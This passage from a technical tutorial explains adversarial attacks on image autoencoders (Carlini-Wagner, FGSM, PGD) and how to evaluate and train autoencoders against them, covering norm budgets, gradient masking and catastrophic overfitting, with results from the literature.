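function carlini_wagner(x, tau):
    r0 = G(x)
    best = none
    lo, hi, c = 0, infinity, 0.01
    repeat 20 times:
        start = clip(x + small random noise, 0.001, 0.999)
        w = arctanh(2 * start - 1)
        found = false
        repeat 10,000 times:
            x_adv  = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
            dist   = sum((x_adv - x)^2)
            damage = sum((G(x_adv) - r0)^2)
            if damage >= tau^2:
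                found = true
                if dist is the smallest so far: best = x_adv
            loss = dist + c * max(tau^2 - damage, 0)
            update w with one Adam step to reduce loss
        if found: hi = c
        else:     lo = c
        c = (lo + hi) / 2 if hi is finite, otherwise 10 * c
    return best
```

The untargeted version needs the random noise at the start because both the distance and the damage have zero gradient at the clean image. An optimiser that starts there never moves, whatever the value of $c$. The attack would then find no adversarial example, which would look like the best possible result for the autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner also describe starting from several random points near the original image, but they do so because gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum.

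### Keeping the pixels valid

The change of variables $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ is the same as in the classifier version. Carlini and Wagner give two reasons for using it instead of clipping. Clipping the image after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping is part of the loss, a pixel past the limit has zero gradient, so the optimiser can't move it back into range.

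Autoencoder studies often use MNIST, where black pixels have value 0. Under this change of variables, 0 corresponds to $w = -\infty$, so the pseudocode first moves the starting values slightly away from 0 and 1. The derivative of the pixel with respect to $w$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001. With plain gradient descent, this factor of 250 applies twice, because the derivative scales both the step in $w$ and the resulting pixel change. The dark background would therefore at first change some 60,000 times more slowly than a grey pixel with the same gradient. Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each variable separately, largely removes the first factor but not the second.

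The choice of method matters less than the choice of $f$. With their best $f$ on MNIST and randomly chosen target classes, Carlini and Wagner found an average L2 distance of 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that directly accepts lower and upper limits for each variable.

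Each pixel in a stored image is also limited to 256 possible values. Carlini and Wagner round their results to these values and count success only after rounding, since their perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter. The autoencoder version should do the same, because it tends to stop right at the threshold $\tau$, and rounding can push the damage back below it.

### Searching for the trade-off constant

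The two-pixel autoencoder shows what $c$ does. Let the threshold be $\tau = 0.3$. Until the damage reaches it, the loss is

$$(1 - 9c)\,\delta_1^2 + (1 - 0.25c)\,\delta_2^2 + 0.09c.$$

If $c$ is below 1/9, both brackets are positive, so any change to the image raises the loss and the attack fails. Between 1/9 and 4, changing the first pixel lowers the loss and changing the second raises it. The optimiser therefore changes only the first pixel and stops at a perturbation of length 0.1, the shortest that does the required damage. Above 4, changing either pixel lowers the loss, so the optimiser starts in the wrong direction by changing both, though it may still shorten the perturbation later.

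The smallest successful $c$ therefore leads the optimiser most directly to the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found much the same on real classifiers. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes to the image. For 70% of images, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the shortest they could find, and for 98% it was within 30%.

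Twenty values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each require 200,000 gradient computations per image, whereas FGSM requires one. For an output attack, each computation runs through both the encoder and the decoder. Some of this computation is avoidable, since Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps in 92% of Carlini and Wagner's runs. The CleverHans attack library lets the user set the number of search steps and iterations, the learning rate and the initial $c$. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing $c$ makes the attack faster. But if the fixed value is too large, the perturbations are longer than necessary and the autoencoder looks more robust than it is. A study that reports Carlini-Wagner distances should therefore give these settings.

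### Reading the result as a distance

The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't limit how far the image may change. If any valid image $y$ has a reconstruction that differs from $G(x)$ by at least $\tau$, the attacker can always succeed by replacing $x$ with $y$. A success rate of 100% then shows only that the autoencoder doesn't give nearly the same output for every image, which is true of any useful autoencoder. In a targeted attack, the attacker can replace $x$ with the target image $x_t$, so the distance between $x$ and $x_t$ is an upper limit on the distance needed. A result close to that limit means that the attack did little more than give the autoencoder a different image.

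An attack's success rate can hide a defence's effect, as Carlini and Wagner's tests of defensive distillation show. They counted an attack as successful however much it had to change the image, and it succeeded on every image with and without the defence. But with randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair for a method that was claimed to stop nearly all attacks, but the 82% increase on CIFAR-10 is not negligible.

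Average distance can be misleading when some attacks fail, because it usually covers only the successes. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of functions for $f$ on MNIST, one of the weaker choices had an average distance of 3.22 and succeeded on 44% of the images, while the best had an average of 3.47 and succeeded on all of them. The weaker function's average was lower because it left out many harder images on which the attack had failed. The median is safer if failures count as infinitely distant. A curve showing the share of images on which the attack succeeds within each distance is better still. One Carlini-Wagner run provides the whole curve, while FGSM needs a separate run for each budget.

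The measured distance is an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that works. If it grows after a change to the autoencoder, either the autoencoder has become harder to attack or the optimiser has become worse at attacking it, for instance because gradients shrink as they pass through the network. A lower bound has to come from a proof. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* derives one from limits on how much the encoder and decoder can stretch distances. If the encoder stretches them by at most $b$ and the decoder by at most $a$, then without sampling noise no perturbation shorter than $\tau/(ab)$ can do damage $\tau$. In the two-pixel example the overall stretch is at most 3, so the bound is $0.3/3 = 0.1$, which equals the distance the attack finds. In a deep network the bound can be far below the measured distance.

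Sampling noise in a VAE can make the measured distance too small. The attack checks the damage up to 200,000 times and keeps the smallest perturbation that ever crossed the threshold, which may have crossed it only because of one unlucky sample. Kos and colleagues avoided sampling in their main results by using the encoder's mean. A tester who does sample can draw fresh samples for the final image and require that the damage exceed $\tau$ in most of them.

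### Why the two attacks favour different directions

Carlini-Wagner searches for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm, while FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount. On the two-pixel autoencoder, Carlini-Wagner changes only the first pixel, a direction with a stretch of 3. FGSM changes both pixels equally, and its direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has a stretch of only $\sqrt{(9 + 0.25)/2} \approx 2.15$.

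| Attack | L2 length for a shift of 0.3 | Largest pixel change for a shift of 0.3 | Shift at L2 length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 0.139 | 0.099 | 0.215 |

FGSM needs a perturbation almost 40% longer in L2 to do the same damage, about 0.14 compared with 0.10, and it does 28% less damage at equal L2 length. FGSM is slightly better when perturbations are measured by the largest pixel change (L-infinity), because it can move the second pixel as well without increasing that maximum.

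FGSM does worse in L2 here because it takes the sign of the gradient, not because it takes only one step. Miyato and colleagues give the one-step attack as $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for L-infinity and $\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ for L2, where $g$ is the gradient. If we start from a small displacement along $(1, 1)$, the gradient is proportional to $(9, 0.25)$. An L2 step of length 0.1 in that direction shifts the output by 0.2999, almost the maximum. Taking the sign of $(9, 0.25)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is the starting direction again.

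In a larger image, a defence can work well against one attack and have little or no effect on the other. Consider an autoencoder with 100 pixels and a diagonal Jacobian that stretches one pixel by 3 and the other 99 by 2. FGSM shifts its output by $\varepsilon\sqrt{9 + 99 \times 4} \approx 20.1\varepsilon$, and Carlini-Wagner needs a distance of $\tau/3$. If a defence reduces the stretch of the 99 pixels from 2 to 0.5, the damage from FGSM falls by 71%, to $5.8\varepsilon$, but the Carlini-Wagner distance stays at $\tau/3$ because the most sensitive pixel hasn't changed. If a second defence instead reduces only the largest stretch, from 3 to 2, the Carlini-Wagner distance rises by half, to $\tau/2$, but the damage from FGSM falls by less than 1%. Neither defence relies on gradient masking. The first improves robustness to changes spread over the whole image, while the second improves robustness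 to changes concentrated on a single pixel.

### Converting budgets between norms

If each of $n$ pixel values may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the L2 length of the change is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 3.5.$$

FGSM uses nearly all of this length on a photograph but less on an MNIST digit, because clipping cancels any change that would make a black pixel darker. If 80% of the pixels are black and the gradient pushes half of those downwards, 40% of the pixels don't change and the L2 length is about 77% of the maximum.

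An L2 budget of 3.5 is much looser than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, even though the longest perturbations they allow have the same L2 length. For example, the L2 budget lets the attacker switch twelve of the 12,288 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. If no perturbation of L2 length 3.5 or less can damage the reconstruction, none within 8/255 can either. But if Carlini-Wagner succeeds at an L2 distance of 2, the perturbation may not fit within 8/255, so the tester has to check its largest pixel change. Even if it doesn't fit, a different perturbation of the same image might fit and still damage the reconstruction.

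The CelebA attacks of Kos and colleagues show why the conversion matters. They made a VAE-GAN reconstruct other people's faces from 64-by-64 images, using perturbations with an average L2 length of 9.78 for the latent attack and 8.98 for the output attack. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, these lengths are 2.8 and 2.6 times the maximum under an 8/255 budget, and a typical pixel value changed by 0.088 or 0.081, more than 20/255. We therefore can't tell from these attacks whether the VAE-GAN would resist a targeted attack within 8/255.

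L2 lengths are also hard to compare across image sizes. Kos and colleagues' latent attack had nearly the same average length on MNIST (2.96) as on SVHN (2.80), but SVHN images have almost four times as many values, so the typical change per value was 0.105 on MNIST and 0.051 on SVHN. Dividing the L2 length by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image, gives this typical change and makes datasets easier to compare.

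A table that puts the damage from FGSM next to the distance from Carlini-Wagner can't show which attack is stronger. To compare them, the tester has to use the same norm for both attacks and fix either the budget or the damage. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* fixes the budget by replacing the usual latent attack's penalty on perturbation size with an explicit L2 limit that is the same for every model.

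Carlini and Wagner instead compared the attacks by the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produced the target class, running FGSM at many values of $\varepsilon$ and using an L-infinity version of their own attack. With random target classes on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded on 51% of images with an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.029, while their attack succeeded on all of them at 0.013. For untargeted attacks on a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, both attacks succeeded on every image at 0.004. FGSM's weakness therefore depends on the task and may hardly show in an untargeted attack on an undefended model. For an autoencoder, the tester would look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM reaches an output distortion of $\tau$. The tester should try a range of values instead of using a binary search, because the damage from a single step doesn't always increase with $\varepsilon$.

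## Setting up adversarial training for an autoencoder

To turn an attack into a defence, the developer runs it inside the training loop and trains the autoencoder to rebuild the clean image from the perturbed one. With PGD and an L-infinity budget, the loop looks like this:

```
for each batch x of clean images:
    d = random values between -eps and eps
    repeat k times:
        g = gradient of sum((G(x + d) - x)^2) with respect to d
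        d = clip(d + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
        d = clip(x + d, 0, 1) - x          # keep pixels valid
    loss = sum((G(x + d) - x)^2) + lam * sum((G(x) - x)^2)
    update the weights with one gradient step on loss, keeping d fixed
```

### The inner attack

FGSM requires the least computation of the inner attacks, but a network can learn to resist its single step and stay vulnerable to other attacks. Carlini-Wagner is poorly suited to the training loop because it sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the min-max problem requires the most damaging perturbation within such a limit. Most developers therefore use PGD.

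PGD's steps must be large enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move along it. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, take $k$ steps of length $2.5\varepsilon/k$ under an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, so the path can be 2.5 times as long as the budget. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, take 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. A pixel would need 30 of these steps to get from its clean value to the edge.

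Krainovic and colleagues start PGD at the unperturbed input. This works because their attack maximises the output's error against the clean image rather than the shift in the output.

### What the attack maximises

The loop above maximises the reconstruction error against the clean image, and the weight update minimises the same error. Danskin's theorem therefore supports the update to the same extent as it does for classifiers.

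*ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) maximises the latent shift instead. It trains autoencoders on one class of images to recognise images outside that class. Each update minimises the reconstruction error on the perturbed image plus 0.1 times the squared latent shift. The latent attack is faster, but the perturbation that moves the code furthest may not be the one that raises the training loss most, so Danskin's theorem no longer applies.

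Another problem with penalizing latent shift is that the encoder can reduce the shift by making all its codes smaller. The reconstruction term only partly prevents this in an ordinary autoencoder. Salehi and colleagues argue that it works because too compact a latent space gives poor reconstructions, but if the encoder divides every code by ten and the decoder multiplies it by ten, the reconstructions stay the same and the squared shift falls by a factor of 100. A VAE is better protected because the encoder's noise would obscure such small codes, and the KL term penalizes shrinking the noise as well.

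For a VAE, the attack could also maximise the whole training loss, including the KL term, but it may then find perturbations that raise the KL term without changing the reconstruction. Moving one coordinate's mean from 0 to 4 adds 8 to the KL divergence even if the decoder ignores that coordinate. Including the KL term makes sense when another program relies on the codes staying close to the prior, but it's better to leave it out if only the reconstruction matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, describe their attack as maximising the VAE loss, but their formula contains only pixel error and LPIPS.

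An autoencoder that cleans images for a classifier has a different purpose, and Li and colleagues accordingly maximise the classifier's loss.

### The target and the clean images

When the autoencoder is trained on a perturbed image, the reconstruction target should be the clean image. If the target were the perturbed image, the autoencoder would learn to copy perturbations. If the target were the autoencoder's own reconstruction of the clean image, the autoencoder could reach zero loss by outputting the same grey image for every input.

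Li and colleagues warn that training on perturbed images alone can lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images that pass through the autoencoder, so they add the clean reconstruction error to the loss. They give this term a weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on MNIST, where accuracy was high without it.

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, also combine the two losses, weighting the perturbed term by 1 on MNIST and 3 on CelebA relative to the clean term. They leave out the perturbed term in the first epochs, when the network's weights are still close to random. Attacking the network then produces more or less random perturbations, and training on them made the network diverge.

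### The size of the budget

Raj and colleagues found that training with a large perturbation budget hurts performance on clean inputs, while a small one adds little robustness. They chose L2 budgets of 2 for MNIST and 3 for CelebA by trial and error. These budgets limit changes to the 100 or 1,000 compressed measurements from which their network reconstructs each image, so the same values do not apply to pixels. For pixel changes, Salehi and colleagues use L-infinity budgets of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on more detailed images.

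Adversarial training may not protect an autoencoder against changes larger than those used in training. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) trained a VAE against changes of size 0.05 to its latent code and tested it with changes of up to 1. Measured by structural similarity, it did better than an ordinary VAE against small changes and worse against large ones. Measured by LPIPS, it looked clearly more robust. A developer should therefore train with changes as large as those the autoencoder has to withstand, and test it with larger ones as well.

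### Training the encoder, the decoder or both

Salehi and colleagues train both the encoder and the decoder, which gives the optimiser the most freedom and is the natural choice for a new autoencoder. But other programs may depend on an existing one. Lee and colleagues, for example, retrain only the encoder because a separate image generator already works with the decoder.

Training only the decoder is a weak defence against perturbed images. If the encoder gives a perturbed 3 exactly the same code as a clean 8, no decoder can turn that code into a 3 in one case and an 8 in the other. But decoder training is the right response to an attacker who edits the code directly, since the encoder has already run by then. To defend against such edits, Lu and Chen attack the codes with PGD after each ordinary update of the whole VAE, then train the decoder to produce the original images from the altered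 codes.

### What the training costs

Each inner step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. An update with $k$ inner steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, or $k+2$ times if the loss includes the clean images. That is 11 or 12 times as much for ten steps, and 41 or 42 times for 40 steps. Li and colleagues put the usual overhead at 10 to 30 times. An inner attack on the latent code takes less computation. If the encoder and decoder need the same amount, ten latent steps and one full update take about six times as much computation as an ordinary update.

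Starting from a trained autoencoder keeps the total training time manageable. Lee and colleagues used ten PGD steps per update and batches of 20 images. Their 5,000 updates took about seven hours on four A5000 graphics cards, which is about five seconds per update, or just under half a second per pass. At the same speed, using Carlini-Wagner with 1,000 steps and a single value of its constant would take 26 days. The full search of 200,000 steps from the previous section would take more than 14 years.

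Some methods avoid running a full attack on every batch. Raj and colleagues train a second network that takes the reconstruction network's input and outputs a perturbation for it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which applies adversarial training to an analysis of a language model's weights, reuses the same perturbations across batches and improves them with three steps on each batch. The paper calls this a heuristic. Training might trap the perturbations in a local extremum where they are no longer harmful, so the evaluation uses new perturbations and more steps. Reusing perturbations is also harder with images, because a perturbation fitted to one image may have little effect on the next.

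### Training on random noise

A denoising autoencoder also receives an altered image and has to output the clean one, but the alteration is random. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022), for example, uses Gaussian noise of varying strength. In the loop above, a random draw replaces the $k$ attack steps, so training takes no more computation than usual.

Random noise is spread across all directions, so it is a weak test of any one of them. On an MNIST digit, a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ typically moves the image by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{784} = \varepsilon/28$ along any one direction. For small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, the expected squared change in the output is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared stretches. The previous section considered an autoencoder that stretches one pixel by 3 and 99 others by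 2. The squares add up to $9 + 396 = 405$, so the most sensitive pixel contributes only about 2% of the expected squared change that noise training would try to reduce.

Stronger noise can make up for much of this. Krainovic and colleagues prove that, for linear denoising of images that lie in a subspace, training with the right amount of additional Gaussian noise gives the same denoiser as adversarial training. They also tested U-nets, image-to-image networks with shortcuts between encoder and decoder layers. Training with noise made these as robust as adversarial training did when the task was to remove noise, but adversarial training made them more robust when the task was to remove blur or reconstruct medical scans from incomplete data.

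The right amount of training noise can be much larger than the attack budget. Suppose 784-pixel images have a typical length of 1 and lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, with existing noise of length 0.4 inside the subspace and an attack budget of 0.3. The formula of Krainovic and colleagues then gives training noise with a total length of about 2.4, eight times the budget. This may partly explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little from training classifiers on noise of the same size as the attack. A study meant to show a benefit from adversarial training should compare it with noise training at a well-chosen noise level.

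### GAN losses and adversarial autoencoders

Many autoencoders are trained with an "adversarial loss" taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A second network, the discriminator, scores how real the reconstructions look. This loss is meant to make the images sharper, and the training uses clean inputs rather than perturbed ones. The VAE-GANs that Kos and colleagues attacked were trained this way, and the autoencoder that Lee and colleagues set out to make more robust had already been trained with such a loss.

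In an adversarial autoencoder, a discriminator learns to distinguish latent codes from random samples of the prior, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This serves the same purpose as the KL term in a VAE. Tabacof and colleagues distinguished this approach from training against adversarial attacks. The method of Raj and colleagues also has two networks compete during training, but its attacker network outputs a perturbation of the input, so the method is adversarial training in the sense used here.

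### A case where training gains nothing

A linear autoencoder shows what adversarial training can and can't remove. Suppose all clean images lie in a subspace, and let $P$ be the projection onto it, so $Px = x$ for every clean image $x$. Consider the autoencoders $W = sP$, where $s$ is between 0 and 1. At $s = 1$ the autoencoder reproduces clean images perfectly, and smaller values of $s$ make both the image and the perturbation fainter.

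For a perturbation $\delta$ of L2 length at most $\varepsilon$, the error is

$$W(x+\delta) - x = -(1-s)\,x + s\,P\delta.$$

The attacker can do the most damage by choosing $\delta = -\varepsilon x/\lVert x\rVert$, which lies in the subspace and makes both terms point the same way. The worst-case error is therefore

$$(1-s)\lVert x\rVert + s\varepsilon = \lVert x\rVert - s\,(\lVert x\rVert - \varepsilon).$$

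If $\lVert x\rVert$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error falls steadily as $s$ rises to 1, so the best choice is $s = 1$. With $\lVert x\rVert = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the worst-case error is 1 at $s = 1$ and 1.9 at $s = 0.9$. Lowering $s$ to 0.9 reduces the error from the perturbation by 0.1 but adds an error of 1 by dimming the image. Ordinary training also gives $s = 1$, so adversarial training would take many times as much computation to produce the same autoencoder.

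Krainovic and colleagues prove a more general version for expected squared error. For a subspace of high dimension, the best symmetric linear map is again a multiple of $P$. If the input contains no other noise, the multiple is 1 when the typical length of the images exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. When the multiple is 0, the best defence is to return a blank image. Their U-net denoisers also learned to output zero when the training budget was very large.

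If the input already contains random noise, adversarial training may change the result only slightly. In the example with images of length 1, noise of length 0.4 and a budget of 0.3, it lowers the best multiple from 0.86 to 0.76. The typical worst-case error falls from 0.630 to 0.615, while the error without an attack rises from 0.371 to 0.387.

### A case where training helps at no cost

The first autoencoder ignored every change that pointed out of the subspace. Suppose now that it responds to one such direction. Let $v$ be a unit vector perpendicular to the subspace and $u$ a unit vector inside it, and let

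$$W = P + 3uv^\top.$$

A clean image has no component along $v$, so $W$ still reproduces it perfectly and the ordinary training loss is zero. But a perturbation along $v$ comes out three times as large, looking like a change along $u$. The attacker can combine this with a direct change along $u$. If the perturbation is $a$ along $u$ and $b$ along $v$, the error is $a + 3b$, and its maximum under $a^2 + b^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ is

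$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}\;\varepsilon \approx 3.16\,\varepsilon.$$

For two-pixel images, the clean images could be those whose second pixel is 0, and the autoencoder could output $(x_1 + 3x_2,\, 0)$. It returns the clean image $(10, 0)$ unchanged, but adding the perturbation $(0.32, 0.95)$, which has length about 1, changes the output to about $(13.2, 0)$. Adversarial training penalizes this error and so reduces the factor of 3. With a factor of $g$, the worst-case error for a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{1 + g^2}\,\varepsilon$, which falls to its minimum of $\varepsilon$ at $g = 0$. The autoencoder still returns clean images unchanged.

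Ordinary training can leave an autoencoder sensitive to changes that never occur in its training images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show why this happens in small classifiers. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only along directions that occur in the training images, so the part of the weights perpendicular to those directions keeps its random initial value. The same argument applies to the first layer of a fully connected autoencoder. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for the weights attached to it is always zero, but an attacker can still change that pixel.

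Some remedies for this fault take less computation than adversarial training. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights or an L2 penalty on the weights reduce it, and random noise also works because it adds $\sigma^2 g^2$ to the expected loss. But adversarial training may do more than a weight penalty. On MNIST and CelebA, Raj and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had lower worst-case errors than networks trained with a weight penalty or with limits on how much each layer can stretch its input. The result is more convincing because they tested with a form of PGD rather than the attacker network used in training, but they did not compare against noise training.

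### How far the linear results carry over

Adversarial training can remove excess sensitivity, but a linear autoencoder can't remove a perturbation that turns one valid image into another without damaging clean images. A nonlinear autoencoder can sometimes avoid this tradeoff, such as when clean images are isolated points at least 10 apart and perturbations have size at most 1. It could then remove every perturbation by returning the nearest clean image.

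Adversarial training works only when the clean images are far enough apart. If two clean images are $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them. The autoencoder has only one output for that image, so the output is at least $\varepsilon$ away from one of the two originals. Handwritten digits vary gradually in slant and thickness, so we should expect many such pairs, and no training method can get the worst-case error below $\varepsilon$ for both images in a pair.

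In practice, the repair can also make reconstructions less accurate, because real images lie only roughly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 directions for 95% in CIFAR-10. The remaining directions hold some real detail, which an autoencoder loses if it ignores them. In a deep network, the same weights also process both the useful and the harmful directions.

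Adversarial training can harm clean reconstructions much more when the network has to recover information that its input has nearly lost. Raj and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which a measurement multiplies the second pixel by a small number $r$. Exact reconstruction requires multiplying it by $1/r$, which also magnifies any perturbation. Their version of adversarial training, which uses one shared perturbation for all images and weights clean and perturbed errors equally, replaces this factor with $r/(r^2 + 0.5\varepsilon^2)$. With $r = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor falls from 100 to about 2. This makes the autoencoder far less sensitive to perturbations, but it restores the second pixel to only about 2% of its true value.

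A plain autoencoder receives the image itself, so it is closer to the denoising networks of Krainovic and colleagues, which were fairly robust even after ordinary training. Before starting adversarial training, a developer can estimate how much it could help by attacking the existing autoencoder with PGD and dividing the output distortion by the L2 length of the perturbation. This ratio is 1 for the projection $P$ and 3.16 for the autoencoder with the extra response. If a strong attack gives a ratio near 1, a large improvement would require moving perturbed images back to the right clean image, which is possible only where clean images are far apart.

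## Testing the trained model against attacks it was not trained on

After adversarial training, an attack with the same perturbation budget should distort the autoencoder's output less than before. Less distortion can mean that the autoencoder has become less sensitive, or that harmful perturbations still exist but misleading gradients keep the attack from finding them, which is called gradient masking. The training loss falls in both cases, so the tester has to try other attacks to distinguish them.

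Most of the evidence comes from classifiers and dates from 2017 to 2022. Autoencoders can have the same faults, because the faults don't depend on labels.

### Training on one-step attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained on one-step attacks can reach a low loss on FGSM images in two ways. It can become robust to every perturbation in the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient no longer points to a harmful perturbation.

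One pixel is enough to show how this could happen in an autoencoder. Suppose a developer trains with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, using the error against the original image as the loss. After training, the error depends on the change to the pixel as follows, with straight lines between the values:

| Change to the pixel | −0.1 | −0.005 | 0 | +0.005 | +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.300 |

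At the clean value, the error grows as the pixel gets darker, so FGSM darkens the pixel by the full 0.1. This causes no error, although brightening the pixel by 0.1 would have caused an error of 0.3. If the attacker computes the gradient at 0.01 above or below the clean value instead, the gradient points towards brighter values and FGSM causes the error of 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, after one-step adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 16/256. Training used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest score. The table shows how often the ordinary and adversarially trained networks misclassified images.

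| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Adding a random start to the attack used in training raises the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the network looks almost immune to the original attack. Adversarial images computed on a different network, Inception v4, also cause more errors than the one-step attack with full access to the trained network's gradients. On a network without adversarial training, full access gives the attacker a clear advantage, as expected.

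Training had made the one-step attack itself weaker. The trained network's gradients pointed in less useful directions, although their average length was greater than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10). One-step images computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks: Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

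A random start is useful for testing but doesn't make one-step training safe. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on one-step attacks with random starts, and its accuracy was above 90% against the same attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

One proposed defense is to train partly on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, so that the network in training can't weaken them. For a larger classifier, this reduced the worst error rate under attacks computed on other networks from 34.5% to 27.0%. However, attackers with full access to the network who used several steps or a random start could still fool it about as often as before.

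### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FGSM training can work well, but that in some runs accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The paper calls this catastrophic overfitting. Starting FGSM at the clean image or taking too large a step makes it more likely, as do some learning-rate schedules and training lengths.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a final robust accuracy of 0.00% for FGSM training without early stopping and 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD. Random starts help, but not enough for larger budgets. At 16/255, FGSM training with random starts reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. The paper argues that random starts help because they make the final perturbation shorter on average, which makes a linear approximation of the loss more accurate. If the start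 is uniform within the budget and the step has size $\varepsilon$, the L2 length after clipping to the budget is typically $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 82%, of what it would be without a random start.

Random starts may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), training collapsed at around epoch 20 without random starts and epoch 70 with them, so a developer who used them and stopped at epoch 60 would not have seen the collapse. Training with two PGD steps did not collapse.

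One-step training can still work almost as well as PGD training. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) describes a method that learns where to start the step. A model trained this way reached 52.81% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 53.33% for PGD training, and took a third as long to train.

*Fast is better than free* recommends measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping when it drops. An autoencoder has no accuracy, so the developer can instead measure output distortion on a fixed batch after each epoch, under both FGSM and PGD. PGD should normally cause somewhat more distortion. If distortion keeps falling under FGSM but jumps under PGD, the developer should go back to the weights from before the jump and train with more attack steps.

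### A change of norm

Many developers train with an L-infinity budget, while the usual Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the L2 norm, so the protection may carry over poorly. In MNIST, for example, most pixels are close to black or white, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white makes classifiers about as robust as adversarial training does. An autoencoder could learn to do the same rounding. If the clean image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1, rounding at 0.5 removes every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, even one with an L2 norm of $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$.

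But an L2 attacker can raise ten black pixels to just above 0.5. This takes a perturbation of length $0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$ and changes the output by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The rounding autoencoder therefore doubles the length of this perturbation, which makes it worse than an autoencoder that copies its input, even though it looks perfect under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack might not reveal this weakness, because rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere.

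Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, list several such weaknesses in MNIST classifiers trained with L-infinity PGD. An attacker can add the same constant to every pixel, rotate the image by 20 degrees before the attack, or flip five pixels at random. They report that slightly extending the permitted changes can make the adversarially trained network perform worse than an equivalent undefended one.

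Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay, which penalises large weights. For a simple linear classifier of the digits 3 and 7, a strong weight penalty lowered the error rate under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 99% to 59%, but raised the error on clean images from 1.6% to 4%. A much stronger penalty lowered the FGSM error to 25%, but they do not take this single score as proof of greater robustness. They recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes for several kinds of attack.

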